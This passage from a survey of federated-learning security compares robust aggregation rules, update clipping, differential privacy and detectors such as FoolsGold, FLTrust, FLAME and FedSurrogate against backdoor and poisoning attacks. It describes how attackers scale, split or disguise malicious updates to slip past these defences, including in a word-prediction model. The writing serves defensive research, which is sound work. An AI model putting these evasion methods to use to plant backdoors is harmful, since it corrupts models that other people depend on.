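A robust rule ignores some of the information in honest updates, so the operator loses some accuracy even if no client is corrupt. The mean of K values from a normal distribution with variance σ² has variance σ²/K. When K is large, the variance of the median is about (π/2) × σ²/K, or about 1.57 times as much. A server that uses the median would therefore need about 157 honest clients to match the precision of a plain average over 100.

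The 10% trimmed mean has only about 1.06 times the variance of the mean, since it still averages 80% of the values. In both cases the extra variance is a constant factor, so it doesn't appear in the error rates above.

Krum returns a single client's update and so loses most of the benefit of averaging, at least when there are many parameters. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a range of rules and found that Krum was less accurate than most of the others even without an attack. The gap was wider with 1,000 clients than with 100, as one would expect, because adding clients improves a plain average but not a single update.

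### Tests on handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, dividing its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits at random among the clients. The corrupt clients changed every label from y to 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients as prescribed. They sent no extreme values and planted no backdoor.

One test used a logistic regression model, a simple classifier with a convex loss, trained across 40 clients, two of them corrupt. The other used a convolutional neural network, a standard image classifier, trained across ten clients, one of them corrupt. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent.

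| Model | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

Under plain averaging, one corrupt client in ten lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 percentage points, even though the client's gradients were of ordinary size. Both robust rules recovered most of that loss for the neural network and nearly all of the loss for logistic regression.

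With the neural network, the median's accuracy was still 6.9 points below that of plain averaging without an attack, and the trimmed mean's was 3.6 points below. Yin and colleagues did not test the robust rules without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the corrupt client and how much from the rules themselves. They also set β to the true share of corrupt clients, which an operator would not know.

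In a further test, ten clients each trained a logistic regression model on their own data, and the server combined the finished models once. The test is closer to federated averaging in that clients train for a while before they send anything. One client had random labels. With the mean, accuracy was 91.8% without the attack and 83.7% under attack. With the median, it was 89.0% under attack. The proof for this one-round method covers only quadratic losses, so it does not apply to logistic regression.

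These small tests used an easy dataset, i.i.d. data and a crude attack. They show that the rules can work as the theory predicts when its main assumption holds. Zhu and colleagues later tried stronger attacks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and again divided the data at random. The trimmed mean failed against an attack designed for it, and both the median and the trimmed mean failed against the model-poisoning attack of Bhagoji and colleagues.

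### The cost of many parameters

The bounds given so far leave out the number of parameters, d, which matters a great deal for neural networks. The median and the trimmed mean limit the error in each parameter separately. If corrupt clients can shift every parameter by 0.01, they can move a model with 10,000 parameters a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. With 2.7 million parameters, the distance is about 16.

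The theorem for the median also requires many clients. One of its conditions is that α + √(d × log(…)/(K(1 − α))), plus a term for skewness, is less than one half. For the image classifier with 2.7 million parameters, meeting this condition would take more than ten million clients in each round, even without the logarithm, while experiments usually have ten. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its bound grows in proportion to d.

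Yin and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that their rates may not depend optimally on d. Their 2019 paper gives this dependence explicitly and adds a rule called *iterative filtering*. The bounds below are for the length of the true gradient at the final model. The last column gives the effect of the corrupt clients for α = 0.1, n = 100 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Rule | Bound | Effect of corrupt clients |
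|---|---|---|
| Median | α√d/√n + d/√(nK) + √d/n | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | αd/√n + d/√(nK) | 100 |
| Iterative filtering | √α/√n + √d/√(nK) | 0.03 |
| Lower bound for any rule | α/√n + √d/√(nK) | 0.01 |

These are upper bounds, so the trimmed mean may do much better than 100. Under different assumptions, Zhu and colleagues give the trimmed mean the same dependence on d as the median. They also report that the geometric median does no better in this respect, even though it treats each update as a whole.

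### How filtering works

Filtering works because corrupt clients have to push in a common direction to move the average far. Suppose again that d = 10,000 and that honest values have a standard deviation of 0.1 for each parameter. A tenth of the clients are corrupt, and each adds 0.1 to every parameter. For any single parameter, these values are only one standard deviation from the centre and look normal. But the shifts add up to a distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 along one direction. Honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along that direction, so the corrupt ones are 100 standard deviations away.

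The server doesn't know the direction in advance. In the version of filtering that Zhu and colleagues use, it goes through these steps:

1. Give all updates equal weight and compute their average.
2. Find the direction along which the updates vary most.
3. If the variance along that direction is below a set threshold, return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, reduce the weight of each update according to its squared distance from the average along that direction. The farthest update gets a weight of zero, and the server removes it.
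5. Compute the new weighted average and go back to step 2.

Honest clients may lose some weight too, but once the variance is low in every direction, the remaining corrupt clients can no longer move the average far.

Zhu and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, filtering comes close to the best possible rate, including its dependence on d. In their tests, filtering and a related method were the only rules that did well against every attack. But they set the variance threshold ten times higher for one attack, which started from a pre-trained model, and an operator has to set the threshold without knowing which attack will come.

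### A higher price under weaker assumptions

Zhu and colleagues drop the conditions on skewness and extreme values, which they consider hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. They assume only that the variance of the gradients is bounded in every direction. Under this weaker assumption, the unavoidable effect of corrupt clients rises from α/√n to √(α/n). With α = 0.1 and n = 100, it rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, and the ratio between the two is larger when α is smaller.

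Honest data may contain rare but important examples. Suppose one data point in 950 has the value 10 and all others are 0, so the true average is about 0.01. About a tenth of clients with 100 data points each will have at least one of the rare points and report a value above 0. The server cannot tell whether these clients are honest or whether the true average is 0 and a tenth of the clients are corrupt.

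An operator may not be able to work out the cost in advance, because the formula depends on how often extreme values occur in honest clients' data, which the server cannot see in federated learning.

### Making filtering affordable

Filtering needs much more computation than the median. The usual method finds the direction of greatest variance by computing a table with d × d entries. For 2.7 million parameters, the table would have about 7 trillion entries and take up 29 terabytes at four bytes each. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls such methods impractical for large models because of the memory and computation they need.

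Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by splitting the parameters into blocks of 1,000 and filtering each block separately. This loses part of the advantage, because the error grows with the square root of the number of blocks. For a model with 2.7 million parameters, which has 2,700 blocks, the factor is about 52, compared with about 1,640 for rules that treat every parameter separately.

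*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents RandEigen, a faster method. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of values the server receives, and its bound on the error that corrupt clients can cause does not grow with d. It was about 15 times as fast as earlier filtering even with only 1,000 parameters. RandEigen makes some choices at random, which hinders attackers who aim to stay just below a fixed threshold. The proof guarantees a correct result on average over these choices.

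In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server first uses a random projection to compress each update to a much shorter list of numbers. It applies a robust rule to the short lists, then computes a weighted sum of the original updates. For large models, the whole process takes time of the same order as reading the updates into memory. The method works with various robust rules, including ones that would be too slow on the full updates.

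*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) argues that the usual definition of a robust rule hides how the error depends on the number of parameters, d. That definition measures the differences between honest clients by their total size over all parameters. A stricter definition measures them only along the direction in which they are largest, and a server that uses a rule meeting it can improve the error bound by a factor of up to √d.

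The number of parameters also matters less if most of them are zero in the best model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) obtains error rates of the same order as those of Yin and colleagues for linear models of this kind, even when the models have more parameters than there are data points. The result does not extend to neural networks.

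## The case that capping each update is enough

Model replacement depends on an update far longer than any honest one. Supporters of clipping therefore conclude that the server can keep the plain average, and its accuracy, if it first shortens any update that is too long. Sun and colleagues at Google made this case in 2019, soon after the first papers on backdoors in federated learning.

### How clipping works

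The server sets a limit S and measures the length of each update. (S here stands for the limit, not for the sum of honest updates as in the formula for model replacement.) It then computes:

clipped update = update × min(1, S/length)

The server leaves an update within the limit unchanged, because S/length is then at least 1. If an update is twice as long as the limit, the server halves it. Every parameter shrinks by the same factor, so the update's direction doesn't change.

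Suppose the limit in the one-parameter example is 0.05. The length of a single number is its absolute value, and the longest honest update is 0.05, so clipping leaves the honest updates unchanged. It shrinks the attacker's update from 30 to 0.05. After the server multiplies by 1/100, the attacker moves the parameter by 0.0005 instead of 0.3. The server would have to pick the attacker 600 times for the parameter to reach 2.3, which would take about 6,000 rounds because it picks a given client about once in ten rounds.

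This assumes that honest training never reverses the malicious change. Suppose that one malicious client takes part in every round, and that honest training moves the parameter 1% of the way back to 2.0 each time. The parameter then settles at 2.05, where honest training removes the same 0.0005 per round that the malicious client adds. The attack fails because it needs the parameter to pass 2.3. If the trigger is so rare that honest training moves the parameter back by only 0.1% per round, the parameter passes 2.3 after about 900 rounds. Clipping therefore protects much better when honest clients have data that contradict the backdoor.

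If the server clips each update to a maximum length S and moves the model by the full average, m malicious clients among K can push the model a distance of at most (m/K) × S in one round. This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters, but S has to suit the model. In the earlier example, with 10,000 parameters and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, honest updates have a length of about 10. If S is 10 and a tenth of the clients are malicious, they can push the model a distance of up to 1, which is about the same as the bound for the median. Clipping therefore doesn't improve on the median's worst case, but it does keep the full weight of any honest update within the limit.

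### The test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST digits written by 3,383 people, with roughly 100 images from each. Each person was one client, and differences in handwriting made the data naturally heterogeneous. The server picked 30 clients per round.

The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s written by certain people. With 30 such people, the backdoor covered about 300 images. Honest clients could hold the same kinds of 7s, correctly labelled.

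Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the limit and can train a backdoored model whose enlarged update just fits within it. Against such an attacker, discarding overlong updates works no better than clipping them, because the attacker never sends an update that exceeds the limit.

Sun and colleagues tested attackers controlling 3.3% of clients (about 112 people), which puts one malicious client in a typical round, and 0.33% (about 11 people), which puts one in every ten rounds. Even without clipping, the backdoor worked less well once the fraction fell below 1%. They mention that a real system may have ten million phones or more, and 1% of ten million is 100,000. This is a large part of their case, though how many phones an attacker could control is a separate question.

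The tests of different limits on update length used one malicious client in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. With 30 clients per round, one client can move the model by up to 0.1 under the limit of 3 and 0.17 under the limit of 5, so the difference between a limit that worked and one that failed was quite small.

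Sun and colleagues then kept the limit of 5 and added *Gaussian noise*, random numbers from a normal distribution, to every parameter. This weakened the backdoor further and reduced accuracy only slightly. The limit forces the backdoor to be a small change to the parameters, which random changes can probably disrupt. The amount of noise is unclear because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, but a figure label gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, more than six times 0.025.

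The paper gives no method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise. An operator who can see the lengths of honest updates could start from those, but secure aggregation hides them.

Sun and colleagues claim only that clipping may be a valid defence against the attacks known at the time. They expected an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to the question in Sun's title with the subtitle of *Attack of the Tails* (2020), "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their attack uses rare inputs as triggers, so training by honest clients does little to remove the backdoor.

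### A test with a thousand clients per round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping and noise on word prediction, with less favourable results. The server picked 1,000 clients per round, clipped their updates and added Gaussian noise to the average. In the system they copied, the server sends the clipping limit to every client, so the attacker knew the limit and scaled its updates to stay within it. The researchers measured backdoor accuracy after a single round.

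The attack still worked when 5% of the clients in the round were malicious, though much better for some trigger sentences than for others. In tests with a limit of 15, five of the ten sentences dropped out because they needed larger updates.

The formula for the largest possible push helps to explain both results. If the server moves the model by the full average, 50 malicious clients with updates of length 15 can push it by 50/1,000 × 15 = 0.75. The earlier measurements for the pasta sentence, from 26.7 to 89.5, included a scaling factor of 80. Without it, the backdoored models were between 0.33 and 1.12 away from the shared model, and four of the five were closer than 0.75. A single malicious client could push the model by only 0.015, far too little to reach any of them.

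The test shows that 50 clients acting together can plant a backdoor despite clipping, at least with some sentences. This does not contradict the claim that clipping stops one client from planting a backdoor in one round.

Noise hindered the attack less than clipping did. Backdoor accuracy was still 25% with noise of 0.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues could make the attack ineffective by combining a low clipping limit with a lot of noise, but this also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

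Sun and colleagues found that capping updates caused almost no loss of accuracy. Their task is easier than word prediction. Most honest updates had a norm below 2, and the attack needed a limit above 3 to succeed, so a limit between 2 and 3 could stop the attack and leave most honest updates unchanged. In word prediction, users differ more and some backdoors need only a small change to the model, so there may be no limit that does both.

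The server could set the limit at the median length of the updates in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected this because it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. In the one-parameter example with the attacker's update of 30, the median length is 0.02. The attacker would then need 1,500 appearances instead of 600, but the server would also shorten three of the nine honest updates.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) still sets its main limit at the median update length, and it combines clipping with filters for suspicious updates. Clipping made some of these filters considerably more robust, so it can be useful even where it is not enough alone.

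### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Clipping and noise come from *differential privacy*, a formal limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one contributor. At the client level, it limits how much one client can change the result. Let A be any set of possible final models, such as all those with a certain backdoor. Training is differentially private at the client level if, for every such set and every client:

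P(model in A, with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A, without the client) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The server achieves the guarantee by clipping each client's update, which limits the change one client can make, and then adding enough noise to hide a change of that size.

Suppose ε = 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. If a backdoor would have a 1% chance of appearing without a certain client, that client can raise the chance to at most 2.7%, whatever it sends. This limit is a side effect of a guarantee designed for privacy, and it has two weaknesses as a defence.

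The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who controls several clients. The inequality applies once for each client, so the factor for five clients is e^5, or about 148. The resulting limit on the probability is 148%, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The attack may still fail in practice, but the formula no longer rules out success.

The noise needed for a strong guarantee also tends to harm the model. Sun and colleagues therefore added much less noise than is usual for privacy, and called the result "weak" differential privacy. They chose the amount by experiment, so their evidence that it works comes from the test on digits rather than from the formula. Other researchers have used clipping and noise to derive formal certificates against backdoors, under further assumptions.

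Many systems use *sample-level* differential privacy instead, which protects single training examples. Each client clips the gradient from each example and adds noise before sending anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested whether this also protects the model against backdoors. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, the malicious clients also followed the privacy procedure. With two malicious clients among the 30 in a round, the attack success rate was 41%, compared with 89% when those two left out the noise. With six, it was 97% even with the noise.

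The noise also made it harder to detect malicious updates. Several detectors removed honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately because both contained the same kind of noise, and attackers who colluded to exploit this were even more successful. The defence that Sun and colleagues tested avoids this problem because the server adds the noise and could inspect the updates first. But an operator who combines client-side noise with a detector may get less protection than expected.

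### Recent evidence on clipping

The 2025 benchmark *BackFed* contains some of the strongest evidence both for and against clipping. It tests a scaled attack in a single round, and attacks over 300 rounds in which malicious clients poison their data and take part whenever the server picks them. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwritten characters, plain average | Handwritten characters, clipping |
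|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, scaled update, fixed pattern | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, rare inputs as triggers | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, trigger optimised by the attacker (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Clipping stopped the scaled attack almost completely, as Sun and colleagues would have predicted, but it made little difference to these repeated attacks. *BackFed* says the median and the trimmed mean fail against repeated attacks because each batch contains only a few poisoned examples, so the malicious updates differ only subtly from the rest. This probably applies to clipping too, because clipping leaves updates of ordinary length unchanged.

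Clipping helped somewhat by making the backdoor fade sooner. After the repeated attack with a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging and 127 rounds with clipping.

The last row of the table is a less fair test of clipping. The attacker designs the IBA trigger to fool the model, and on CIFAR-10 it worked on up to 60% of images before any client had sent a poisoned update. That part of the attack is an adversarial example, so no aggregation rule can prevent it by limiting what clients send.

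The results for the other repeated attacks also depend on the settings. An attacker with 10% of all clients controls about three times the larger of the two fractions used in the digits test, and Sun and colleagues reported that success depends heavily on this fraction. *BackFed* refers readers to its code for detailed settings such as the clipping limit, and a tighter limit might have worked better.

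Clipping reduced accuracy only slightly and added little computing time. With no attacker, a model trained with clipping on handwritten characters reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging, 70.8% for the trimmed mean and 54.1% for the median. The server took 0.40 seconds to combine the updates instead of 0.35. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) proposes testing clipping as a replacement for Krum that needs less computation, but describes it as only a partial defence against backdoors.

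A limit on each update does not limit how many malicious updates the server accepts. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compared one attacker with several using the same trigger, a small image pattern. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run of all 30 configurations, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. In one setting with scaled updates, a single attacker that took part four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. They also describe an attack in which colluding clients shorten each of their updates while keeping the sum the same. A length limit does not stop this attack if the attacker has enough clients to bring every update below the limit.

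## The case for detecting and removing backdoored updates

Clipping does little against malicious updates of ordinary length, and a median or trimmed mean discards part of what honest clients send. Supporters of detection consider these rules too blunt. They try to identify malicious clients from the direction of their updates or from changes in particular parts of the network. The server can then remove those clients or give them less weight, and average the rest as usual.

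Most detectors compare directions by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two updates. It is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An attacker cannot alter this measure by scaling an update up or down, because scaling doesn't change the update's direction.

A detector can miss malicious clients or flag honest ones. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest clients that it flags.

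### Malicious clients that resemble one another

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) considers an attacker who runs many clients under different identities (*sybils*). The sybils all push the model towards the same goal, while honest clients train on different data, so the sybils' updates should be unusually similar. The paper's defence, FoolsGold, has five steps.

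1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. These sums vary less by chance than single updates do.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of sums, counting mainly the output parameters that most affect the model's predictions.
3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client.
4. An honest client may resemble a sybil by accident. If client A's highest similarity is lower than client B's, the server reduces A's similarity to B in proportion. Fung and colleagues call this "pardoning".
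5. The server subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1 and divides by the largest result. It then pushes the values towards 0 or 1 and uses them as weights.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to them. Pardoning multiplies the honest client's similarities by 0.3/0.95, so the higher one falls to about 0.09. Subtracting from 1 leaves the honest client with 0.91 and each sybil with 0.05, and dividing by 0.91 gives 1 and about 0.06. At the setting Fung and colleagues used, the final step turns any value below about 0.38 into 0, so the sybils lose all influence.

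The server doesn't need clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers. But it must have access to individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, and at least one honest client must hold examples of each class.

In one test, Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a different handwritten digit and added two sybils that labelled 1s as 7s. With plain averaging, the model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The two sybils outweighed the only honest client that had 1s. With FoolsGold, attacks by five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time on digits and on photographs of faces. FoolsGold also stopped an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients. These attacks used wrong labels without a trigger, but Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold also outperformed a variant of Krum against backdoors.

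FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, because it identifies attackers by the similarity of their updates. In one such test on network traffic records, the server wrongly penalised an honest client as the attacker's accomplice. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a second defence that handles small numbers of attackers.

Honest clients with similar data are another difficulty for FoolsGold. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own detector, re-tested FoolsGold with 20 clients, four of them malicious, all taking part in every round. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, FoolsGold gave low weights to about 38% of honest clients, and the attack success rate averaged 26% over three kinds of backdoor attack, compared with 0.5% on i.i.d. data.

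This is surprising at first, because FoolsGold relies on differences between honest clients. But in the main tests by Fung and colleagues, no two honest clients held the same class. The re-test used a Dirichlet distribution to divide the images, so two honest clients could both have mostly ships, and their updates could resemble each other much as sybils' updates do. With i.i.d. data, no pair of honest clients is unusually similar. FoolsGold probably has most trouble between i.i.d. data and data with no shared classes, where real data are likely to lie.

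### Agreement with a small clean dataset

A server that has only the clients' updates must guess which group of clients is honest. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this guess by giving the server its own small dataset, which the server's operator has kept free of poisoned examples.

1. The server trains the shared model on its clean dataset, as a client would, and obtains a server update.
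2. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server update. If the similarity is negative, the score is 0.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of the server update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Step 3 resembles clipping, except that it also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues argue that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients.

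Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker sends (30, 40). The trust scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. After rescaling, the attacker's update is (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is about (0.75, 0.22). A plain average would be about (10.5, 13.3).

The attacker no longer gains from sending a large update, but its update still gets 27% of the weight because it points partly in the server's direction. The update also moves the second parameter, which the clean data left at 0. A backdoor could enter the same way, through parameters that the clean examples hardly affect.

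Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. On one split of MNIST, a neural network trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4% under every attack they tried, including scaled backdoor updates, which matched plain averaging without an attack. The error rate was the same when 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. But that attack was meant to ruin the model's accuracy, so this result is weaker evidence about backdoors.

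The theorem holds for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the clean data and all the clients' data come from one distribution. Its error bound grows roughly as √(d/m), where d is the number of model parameters and m is the number of clean examples. For the image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and 100 clean examples, this factor is about 164. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of clients, so it doesn't improve when more honest clients join.

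Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAROS* that keeping a clean dataset on the server contradicts the privacy purpose of federated learning. Cao and colleagues, however, say that a server needs only about 100 examples. They mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a dataset, and that an operator can pay people to label digits.

The reply is convincing for keyboard and digit-recognition models. A group of hospitals would find it harder to collect clean examples, because these would have to be patients' records. FLTrust also works only if the clean data don't differ too much from the clients' data overall, and the operator can't check this because it can't inspect the clients' data.

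### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues presented in 2022, needs no clean dataset. It combines a detector with the clipping and noise described in the previous section.

1. The server compares the directions of the updates and groups similar ones with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated points out.
2. It keeps the group that contains most of the clients and discards the rest.
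3. It clips the remaining updates to a limit that it sets anew in each round.
4. It adds random noise to the combined model.

The last two steps are meant to weaken any backdoor that the clustering misses.

FLAME treats membership of the largest group of similar updates as a sign of honesty, whereas FoolsGold treats close resemblance between updates as a sign of collusion. FLAME therefore needs an honest majority. With 990 sybils and ten honest clients, it would probably keep the sybils' updates.

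In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, FLAME brought the average attack success rate below 2% on all four datasets. Main-task accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with plain averaging on MNIST, but 6.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

FLAME also removed about 32% of the honest clients. With 16 honest and four malicious clients, the server discarded about five honest clients in each round to remove four malicious ones.

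Abacha and colleagues attribute these false positives to heterogeneous data, but their figures suggest another cause too. The rate was between 31% and 32% on every dataset, although the datasets differ a lot in difficulty. If the server removes all four malicious clients and 32% of the honest ones, it keeps 11 clients, the smallest possible majority of 20. The clustering may therefore keep a bare majority regardless of the data.

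Heterogeneity also does not explain most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. When the data were i.i.d., accuracy was still 11.5 points lower with FLAME than with plain averaging. The noise probably accounts for part of this gap.

### Searching a few layers

A backdoor often changes only some of a neural network's layers. Suppose two updates are identical except in one layer, where they point in opposite directions, and that layer contributes 1% of each update's squared length. The cosine similarity is 0.98 for the whole updates and −1 for that layer alone. A detector that compares whole updates could easily miss the difference.

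FedSurrogate, the detector that Abacha and colleagues propose, therefore looks for the layers in which clients disagree most.

1. For each layer, the server computes the average difference in direction over all pairs of clients. It selects the five layers with the largest differences.
2. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, using only these layers. The largest group must contain more than half of the clients. The server trusts this group provisionally and treats all other clients as suspects.
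3. It computes a second score from a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages this score over the rounds so far. Using the averages, it moves outliers from the trusted group to the suspects and clears some of the suspects.
4. In the model of each remaining suspect, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client.
5. It averages all the models, giving trusted clients a weight of 1, cleared suspects 0.7 and suspects with replaced layers 0.3.

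An honest client that remains under suspicion keeps some influence, because the server still uses the other layers of its update. The server needs access to individual updates and an honest majority of clients, but no clean data.

Abacha and colleagues describe the third step inconsistently. They write that honest clients have high scores, but their rules move high scorers to the suspect group and clear low scorers. Anyone who wants to use the method would have to check the published code.

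The table gives their results on heterogeneous data as percentages averaged over three attacks: a fixed pattern, a pattern divided among several clients, and Neurotoxin, which places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. AlignIns (2025) is another detector that inspects the directions and signs of updates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Attack success | Honest clients flagged | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Attack success | Honest clients flagged |
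|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.05 | 81.91 | none | 69.75 | 76.62 | none |
| FoolsGold | 86.34 | 25.87 | 38.2 | 66.41 | 3.60 | 11.1 |
| FLAME | 83.30 | 1.79 | 31.9 | 56.75 | 0.29 | 31.9 |
| AlignIns | 87.59 | 60.67 | 41.5 | 65.44 | 0.18 | 14.9 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.65 | 1.77 | 7.5 | 66.68 | 0.24 | 5.4 |

FedSurrogate stopped the attacks about as well as FLAME did, while losing much less accuracy. Its developers ran the comparison, though, and a test by researchers with no defence to promote would be better evidence. The developers also claim the lowest false-positive rate in every test, but in their own results for Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged 1.0% of honest clients and FedSurrogate flagged 7.9%. FoolsGold also found slightly more of the malicious clients in that test.

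AlignIns did very well on CIFAR-100 and failed on CIFAR-10, so success on one dataset says little about the next.

FedSurrogate also stops working before the malicious clients reach a majority. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.6% with up to seven malicious clients out of 20, but rose to 15% with eight and 75% with nine.

### When few clients are malicious

In these tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. When the share is smaller, most of the clients a detector flags are honest, even if its false-positive rate is low. If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server wrongly flags 7.5% of the honest ones, it flags about 74 honest clients and at most ten malicious ones. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, so the model may also lose examples that only they can supply.

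Detectors that collect evidence over many rounds should make fewer mistakes, but they need the same clients to return often. In the Reddit word-prediction task, the server picks a given client about once in 833 rounds, so building up a history for each client would take thousands of rounds.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, reduce false alarms by having several participants check the same update. They study learning without a central server, in which participants send their models directly to their neighbours. Each participant uses its own data to try to reconstruct a trigger from a model it receives. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. When the backdoor is real, they find similar patterns, but in a false alarm the patterns look random and differ between participants.

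This method, ARGUS, cut attack success rates from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within five points of a defence given the identities of the malicious participants. The main method assumes that the trigger is a small patch on an image. It also requires several parties that have their own data and access to the same update, whereas in ordinary federated learning only the server has access to the updates.

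### Thresholds and unfamiliar attacks

Every detector has settings that determine how suspicious an update must be before the server acts. For FedSurrogate, Abacha and colleagues tried five values of one threshold on CIFAR-10. The false-positive rate was 24.7% at the lowest value and 3.7% at the one they chose. They could compare these rates because they knew which clients were malicious. An operator doesn't know this, so can't tune the threshold the same way.

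A setting that suits known attacks may also fail against a new one. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that many defences that supposedly need no knowledge of the attack still assume certain tactics. A test of update length, for instance, works only if attackers change the length.

Abacha and colleagues tried to answer this objection by testing FedSurrogate against attackers who know how it works. Two attacks of their own succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. A third, from earlier research, poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. It succeeded 1.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the share of honest clients flagged rose to 16.4% and accuracy fell to 84.7%. An attack can therefore do some harm through the defence even when the backdoor fails.

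Another response is to let the detector adjust itself. In FAROS, the server measures how much the directions of the updates vary in each round. The less they vary, the more the server exaggerates the differences before comparing updates, because a malicious client may be hiding among the honest ones. It exaggerates less when they vary a lot, to avoid removing honest clients with unusual data. It then averages a core group of the most similar updates and keeps the clients whose updates are closest to that average.

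Hu and colleagues tested FAROS with 200 clients, 20 of them in each round. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used rare inputs as triggers succeeded 63.7% of the time with plain averaging and 5.1% with Scope, an earlier detector that exaggerates by a fixed amount. They report a success rate for FAROS of 2.67% in a table but 4.67% in the text. Main-task accuracy was 85.9% with FAROS and 88.2% with plain averaging.

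FAROS improves only slightly on Scope if the second figure is right. It also doesn't solve the problem of choosing settings, since the operator still has to pick the maximum exaggeration, the size of the core group and the number of clients to keep.

### Repairing the finished model

A server can also try to remove the backdoor from the model after training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier findings that a backdoor often uses neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. (A neuron is a unit of the network that computes a number from the values it receives.) Removing idle neurons, or *pruning*, should therefore damage the backdoor more than the main task.

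Earlier pruning methods needed clean data to find the idle neurons. Wu and colleagues ask the clients instead.

1. Each client runs the finished model on its own data and ranks the neurons of one late layer by their average activation.
2. The server averages the rankings. Alternatively, each client votes on which neurons to remove, and the server counts the votes.
3. The server removes neurons one after another, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a small test set drops too far. If it has no test set, the clients report their own accuracy.
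4. The clients may train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to recover lost accuracy.
5. The server sets unusually large positive or negative parameters in that layer to zero.

Malicious clients can lie about their neurons, but the rankings and votes limit the effect, whereas raw activations would not. With ten clients and 50 neurons, one client can shift a neuron's average rank by at most 4.9 places, or change one vote in ten.

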